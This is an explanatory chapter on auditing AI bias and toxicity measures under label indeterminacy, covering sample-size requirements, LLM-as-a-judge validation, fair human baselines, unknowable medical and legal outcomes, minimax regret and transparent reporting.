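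Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, argues that many bias tests are too small for the claims that researchers base on them. His example is a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to and is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. He calculates the number of sentences needed to claim with 95 percent confidence that the program is biased:

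n > (2σ² + 2Cδ/(3γ)) × ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²

Here δ is the gap (.05), C is the cost of one error (1), γ is the share of the smaller group (.5), ρ is the confidence level (.95) and σ² is the variance, which Ethayarajh sets to its maximum of 4. With these values, an auditor needs 11,903 sentences, about 3.8 times as many as WinoBias contains. With the 3,160 sentences in WinoBias, the gap would have to be at least 9.75 points to reach the same confidence level.

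This is a very cautious figure, because the variance could reach 4 only if the program got every sentence wrong. If it got half of them wrong, the usual formula for two rates would require about 1,540 sentences, and WinoBias would be large enough. Ethayarajh's own check also suggests that his intervals are wider than necessary. When he estimated known gaps from samples as small as 100, his 95 percent intervals contained the true gap every time instead of 95 percent of the time. His main advice still applies to small audits, where neither a gap of zero nor a positive gap shows whether a system is biased.

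### Raters who can defend two answers

So far each rater has given one answer per comment. Yet a rater may think that a comment is toxic if the writer is a stranger and harmless if the writer is a friend, with no way to tell which the writer is. Rating indeterminacy means that more than one rating of the same item is defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people have to pick one answer anyway. It focuses on AI judges, which are language models that rate text in place of people. Developers usually check an AI judge by how often it agrees with the majority of human raters.

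The alternative method has four steps:

1. Each rater marks every answer they find reasonable, which gives a "response set" such as "toxic", "not toxic" or both.
2. The auditor separates three reasons why ratings vary: people read the comment differently, they make slips, and they have different habits when forced to choose between two answers they accept.
3. The auditor sets a cut-off, for example by counting a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters include "toxic" in their sets.
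4. The AI judge answers in the same way, and the auditor measures how often it falls on the same side of the cut-off as the raters do.

In the researchers' notation, the second step is O = F(Eθ). θ is the share of raters who hold each response set, E describes their slips, F describes how they choose one answer when forced to, and O is the share who pick each answer. Two groups of 100 raters who make no slips show why F matters.

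| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Pick "toxic" when forced | Include "toxic" in their set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 30 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Second group | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

In the first group, a quarter of the 40 undecided raters pick "toxic" when forced, which brings the total for "toxic" to 40. The two groups give identical forced answers, although most people in the first would accept that the comment is toxic and most in the second would not. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced answers alone, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the list of answers has an option for every possible set. Adding "both are reasonable" as a third option would be enough here.

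Now suppose an AI judge reads the comment as the first group does, but always picks "toxic" when it accepts both answers. It will say "toxic" 70 percent of the time, and a check against the majority's forced answer will count this as an error. In simulations, differences in how people and AI judges choose between answers they both accept led the usual check to pick a poor judge more than human slips did. Slips make the human answers a less accurate standard for every judge, so they change the judges' ranking less.

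Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges picked by the usual check performed up to 31 percent worse than those picked with response sets. The preprint of the same paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported a worst case of 34 percent, based on five models and one collection of online comments.

The 34 percent also depends on an assumption about the people who rated those comments. They could pick only one answer, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 20 percent or less, the usual check picked the best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it was 30 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the raters' decisions on 55 percent of the comments, compared with 84 percent for another model, Mistral Small.

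Measures based on response sets could fail badly too. Under the assumption that nobody who chose "not toxic" would have accepted "toxic", one such measure picked Mistral Small as the judge. It matched the raters on only 6 percent of the comments, while Claude matched them on 61 percent. An auditor needs to collect real response sets, because guessing them can lead to choosing the wrong judge. This takes raters longer, and some may tick every box to finish quickly.

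### A person in the AI judge's place

An AI judge's agreement with people means little unless the auditor knows how well a person would do in the same position. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined this using ratings of software, such as how well a summary describes a piece of code. Earlier studies had compared AI judges with the pooled rating of all the human raters, but compared individual raters only with each other.

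An AI judge has an advantage if it is compared with the average of several raters while the raters are compared with each other one at a time. Suppose each rater's score is a common value plus an independent random error with a variance of 1. The difference between two raters then has a variance of 2, while the difference between one rater and the average of six others has a variance of 1 + 1/6, or about 1.17. An AI judge as error-prone as a person would therefore appear to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

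He and colleagues make the comparison fairer by leaving out one human at a time and comparing that person with the median of the rest. They do this separately for items on which the raters agreed closely, partly or hardly at all. Choosing contested items because certain raters disagreed on them guarantees that those raters will agree poorly. A person or model whose ratings were not used to choose the items will tend to give ratings nearer the middle. As a further check on the contested items, they therefore also put a person in the AI's role and leave that person's ratings out when choosing the items.

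Three earlier studies had each named a best AI judge, but all three judges scored below the matched human baseline overall. On contested commit messages (programmers' notes on code changes), the fairer comparison with this baseline reduced GPT-4's apparent advantage at judging how well a message explained the change. On contested code summaries, a human in the AI's role showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4 Turbo at judging whether the content was adequate. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better.

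An AI judge might do better or worse on toxicity than on code, but pooling and selection distort any set of ratings in this way. These distortions matter most to an auditor who wants to use a model on the comments that divide people. The matched baseline needs at least four raters per item, but many toxicity datasets have only three.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Sometimes the missing label is a fact that nobody can ever learn. After a cardiac arrest, many patients are in a coma, and doctors and families have to decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies, and no one will know whether that person would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) studies how these unknown outcomes affect software that predicts recovery. It uses records for 2,676 patients at one American hospital. For 1,650 of them, no one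 knows whether they would have recovered, because their life support was withdrawn.

Schoeffer and colleagues define label indeterminacy as occurring when some labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in rests on arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. They filled in the missing outcomes in ten ways and trained a model on each. Some methods used estimates from a panel of 38 experts, with three experts assessing each case. The table shows five of the ten methods. The accuracy score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who recovered above one who did not.

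| How the researchers handled patients whose life support had ended | Accuracy on patients with known outcomes | Patients without known outcomes whom the model gave a 1 percent chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed that none would have recovered | .925 | 52.0% |
| Left them out | .925 | 30.1% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar patient | .924 | 23.4% |
| Used all three experts' estimates | .927 | 6.7% |
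| Used the most optimistic expert's estimate | .926 | 0.6% |

Doctors often use a 1 percent chance of recovery as the threshold for ending treatment. The ten models are equally good by the usual test, but at this threshold one would support ending treatment for about half of the patients with unknown outcomes and another for almost none. For 323 of these patients (19.6 percent), at least one model predicted a chance of 1 percent or less while another predicted more than 10 percent. Adjusting all of a model's predictions up or down would not remove the conflict, because the models also ranked the patients differently.

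Part of the spread probably comes from how the researchers recorded the experts' estimates. The experts chose from ranges such as "5 to 10 percent", and the researchers recorded the top of each range, which makes the predictions of every model trained on these estimates more optimistic. Recording the midpoint would have been just as defensible.

In *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, Steging and Zbiegień (2025) trained models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a trial unfair. They treated rulings by the Grand Chamber, the court's highest body, as the truth. Most cases never reach it, so nobody knows how it would have decided them. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model trained only on Grand Chamber rulings scored 19 on Grand Chamber cases and 0 on ordinary ones. A model also trained on ordinary judgments scored −5 on Grand Chamber cases and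 14 on ordinary ones. So which model looks better depends on whose rulings count as the truth, although the test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases and the scores varied widely between training runs.

Schoeffer and colleagues recommend testing a model in the usual way on cases with known labels, then comparing the predictions of differently trained models on the remaining cases. An auditor can do the same with a content filter by reporting its error rates on comments that nearly everyone reads alike and, for the other comments, the range of error rates across label sets. Schoeffer and colleagues also suggest predicting something that people can check, such as how experts have judged similar cases. An auditor can similarly narrow a claim about bias. For example, an auditor can check the claim "The filter deletes 20 percent of the comments that speakers of the first dialect consider harmless"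 without deciding who is right about toxicity.

### The cost of each mistake

A platform still has to keep the filter or change it. When the range doesn't show which way the bias runs, its managers can compare the consequences of each decision under each label set. One rule, minimax regret, is to work out how far each option falls short of the best option under each label set, then choose the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.

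Suppose that each point of the second filter's gap, in either direction, does one unit of harm. The platform could stop deleting comments automatically. This would bring the gap to zero under every label set, but the additional abuse left online would do 5 units of harm.

| Option | Cost if the gap is 13 | Cost if it is 4 | Cost if it is −2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep deleting automatically | 13 | 4 | 2 | 13 − 5 = 8 |
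| Stop deleting automatically | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 |

By this rule the platform should stop automatic deletion. If the extra abuse counted as 9 units instead of 5, the largest regrets would be 4 for continuing and 7 for stopping, so the platform should continue. The labels are the same in both cases, but the decision changes with how bad abuse is considered to be compared with wrongly deleted comments, and the people who write the comments may judge that differently from the people who receive them. A weakness of the rule is that it depends only on the largest regret, so a single extreme label set can determine the result.

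Irreversible mistakes justify more caution. If a hospital ends treatment too early, nobody can correct the error. Continuing for a few more days costs money and may prolong suffering, but it leaves the decision open. A hospital could therefore act on a prediction that a patient will not recover only if models trained with every reasonable method agree, and ask for a second opinion when they do not.

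Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, built a model with an adjustable setting for how closely it follows experts' estimates for patients whose outcomes are unknown. They used records for 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, of whom 1,429 had unknown outcomes. Following the experts more closely generally made the model less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Shen and colleagues want hospitals to choose this balance openly, according to the clinical harm each kind of failure would cause. The usual evaluation covers only patients with known outcomes, so it hides the choice. For the other patients, they measured the model's agreement with the experts, who could be wrong.

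### What to publish

Readers can challenge such a decision only if they can see how the auditor reached it. Schoeffer and colleagues list four things to report about constructed labels: the method, the reason for choosing it, its assumptions and whether anyone has verified them, and any arbitrary choices. Researchers who tried several methods should report all of them with their results.

Högberg and colleagues, who also want builders to document such choices, call reliability "situated" because it holds only in a particular context. One of their examples is a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. Its makers counted a crater as fresh only if they had one picture of the spot without the crater and a later one with it, so they probably labelled some new craters "not fresh" for lack of an earlier picture. A reader who knows the definition can allow for this, but readers can't allow for details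 that are left out. In another case they cite, the people who prepared a public collection of medical scans had processed the images in undocumented ways that made the task easier. A model's performance fell by 47 percent on newly collected scans.

For the second filter, the published finding might read: "Majority labels show a gap of 13 points against the first dialect, its speakers' labels show a gap of 4, and the specialists' labels show a gap of 2 in the other direction. We cannot say which dialect the filter treats worse. Three of the twelve speakers objected to the specialists' policy because it bans a common greeting." The objection belongs in the report even though the speakers were outnumbered, because it gives the platform something to investigate. Högberg and colleagues note that no standard vocabulary yet exists for describing such limits, so auditors will have to describe them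 in ordinary sentences.

### Wide ranges and convenient choices

Critics can object that an auditor who considers every view will get a range too wide to act on. Adding a label set can widen the range but never narrow it, so one eccentric group of raters could make any audit inconclusive, which might suit a company that doesn't want to fix its filter.

The auditor can narrow the range by setting conditions for a label set to count as defensible. For example, raters should be able to explain their answers and should mostly give the same ones when they see the same comments again. The auditor can also exclude labels that are factually wrong, such as one that calls a deadly mushroom edible. Publishing the result for each label set, not just the two extremes, lets readers see whether a single outlier makes the range wide. The company can also commit beforehand to what it will do if the audit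 is inconclusive, such as having a person review each deletion, so that it gains nothing from confusion.

These measures do not always work. In the cardiac-arrest study, even without the most pessimistic and most optimistic of the ten methods, the share of patients the models classify as nearly hopeless would still range from 6.7 to 43.9 percent. A range that wide is a reason not to use the software for this decision, and reporting a single figure would have hidden it.

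The opposite worry is that auditors will pick the label sets that suit their clients. An audit with three label sets, three reference standards and two measures has 18 possible results. If the system had no bias and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would be statistically significant at the 5 percent level would be about 60 percent. Real results overlap, so the true chance is lower, but an auditor who wanted a particular conclusion would still have many results to choose from.

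Even a single response from a model can leave an auditor to choose which part to count. Gan and colleagues, who varied the wording of 200 stereotypes, also asked models to explain their answers. In 34.2 percent of 7,959 responses, the answer and the explanation differed on whether the model endorsed the stereotype, and the differences usually ran in the same direction. An auditor who had not decided in advance which to count could make the model look better or worse by choosing afterwards.

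Gan and colleagues fixed their set of test conditions in advance, and auditors can do the same with label sets by publishing the list before anyone calculates a result. This stops them from dropping an inconvenient set later, but they could still leave it off the list. To reduce that risk, auditors can let the company and the groups concerned add a label set at the planning stage. Publishing the individual ratings, without the raters' names, also helps, because critics can then combine them in ways the auditors did not try.
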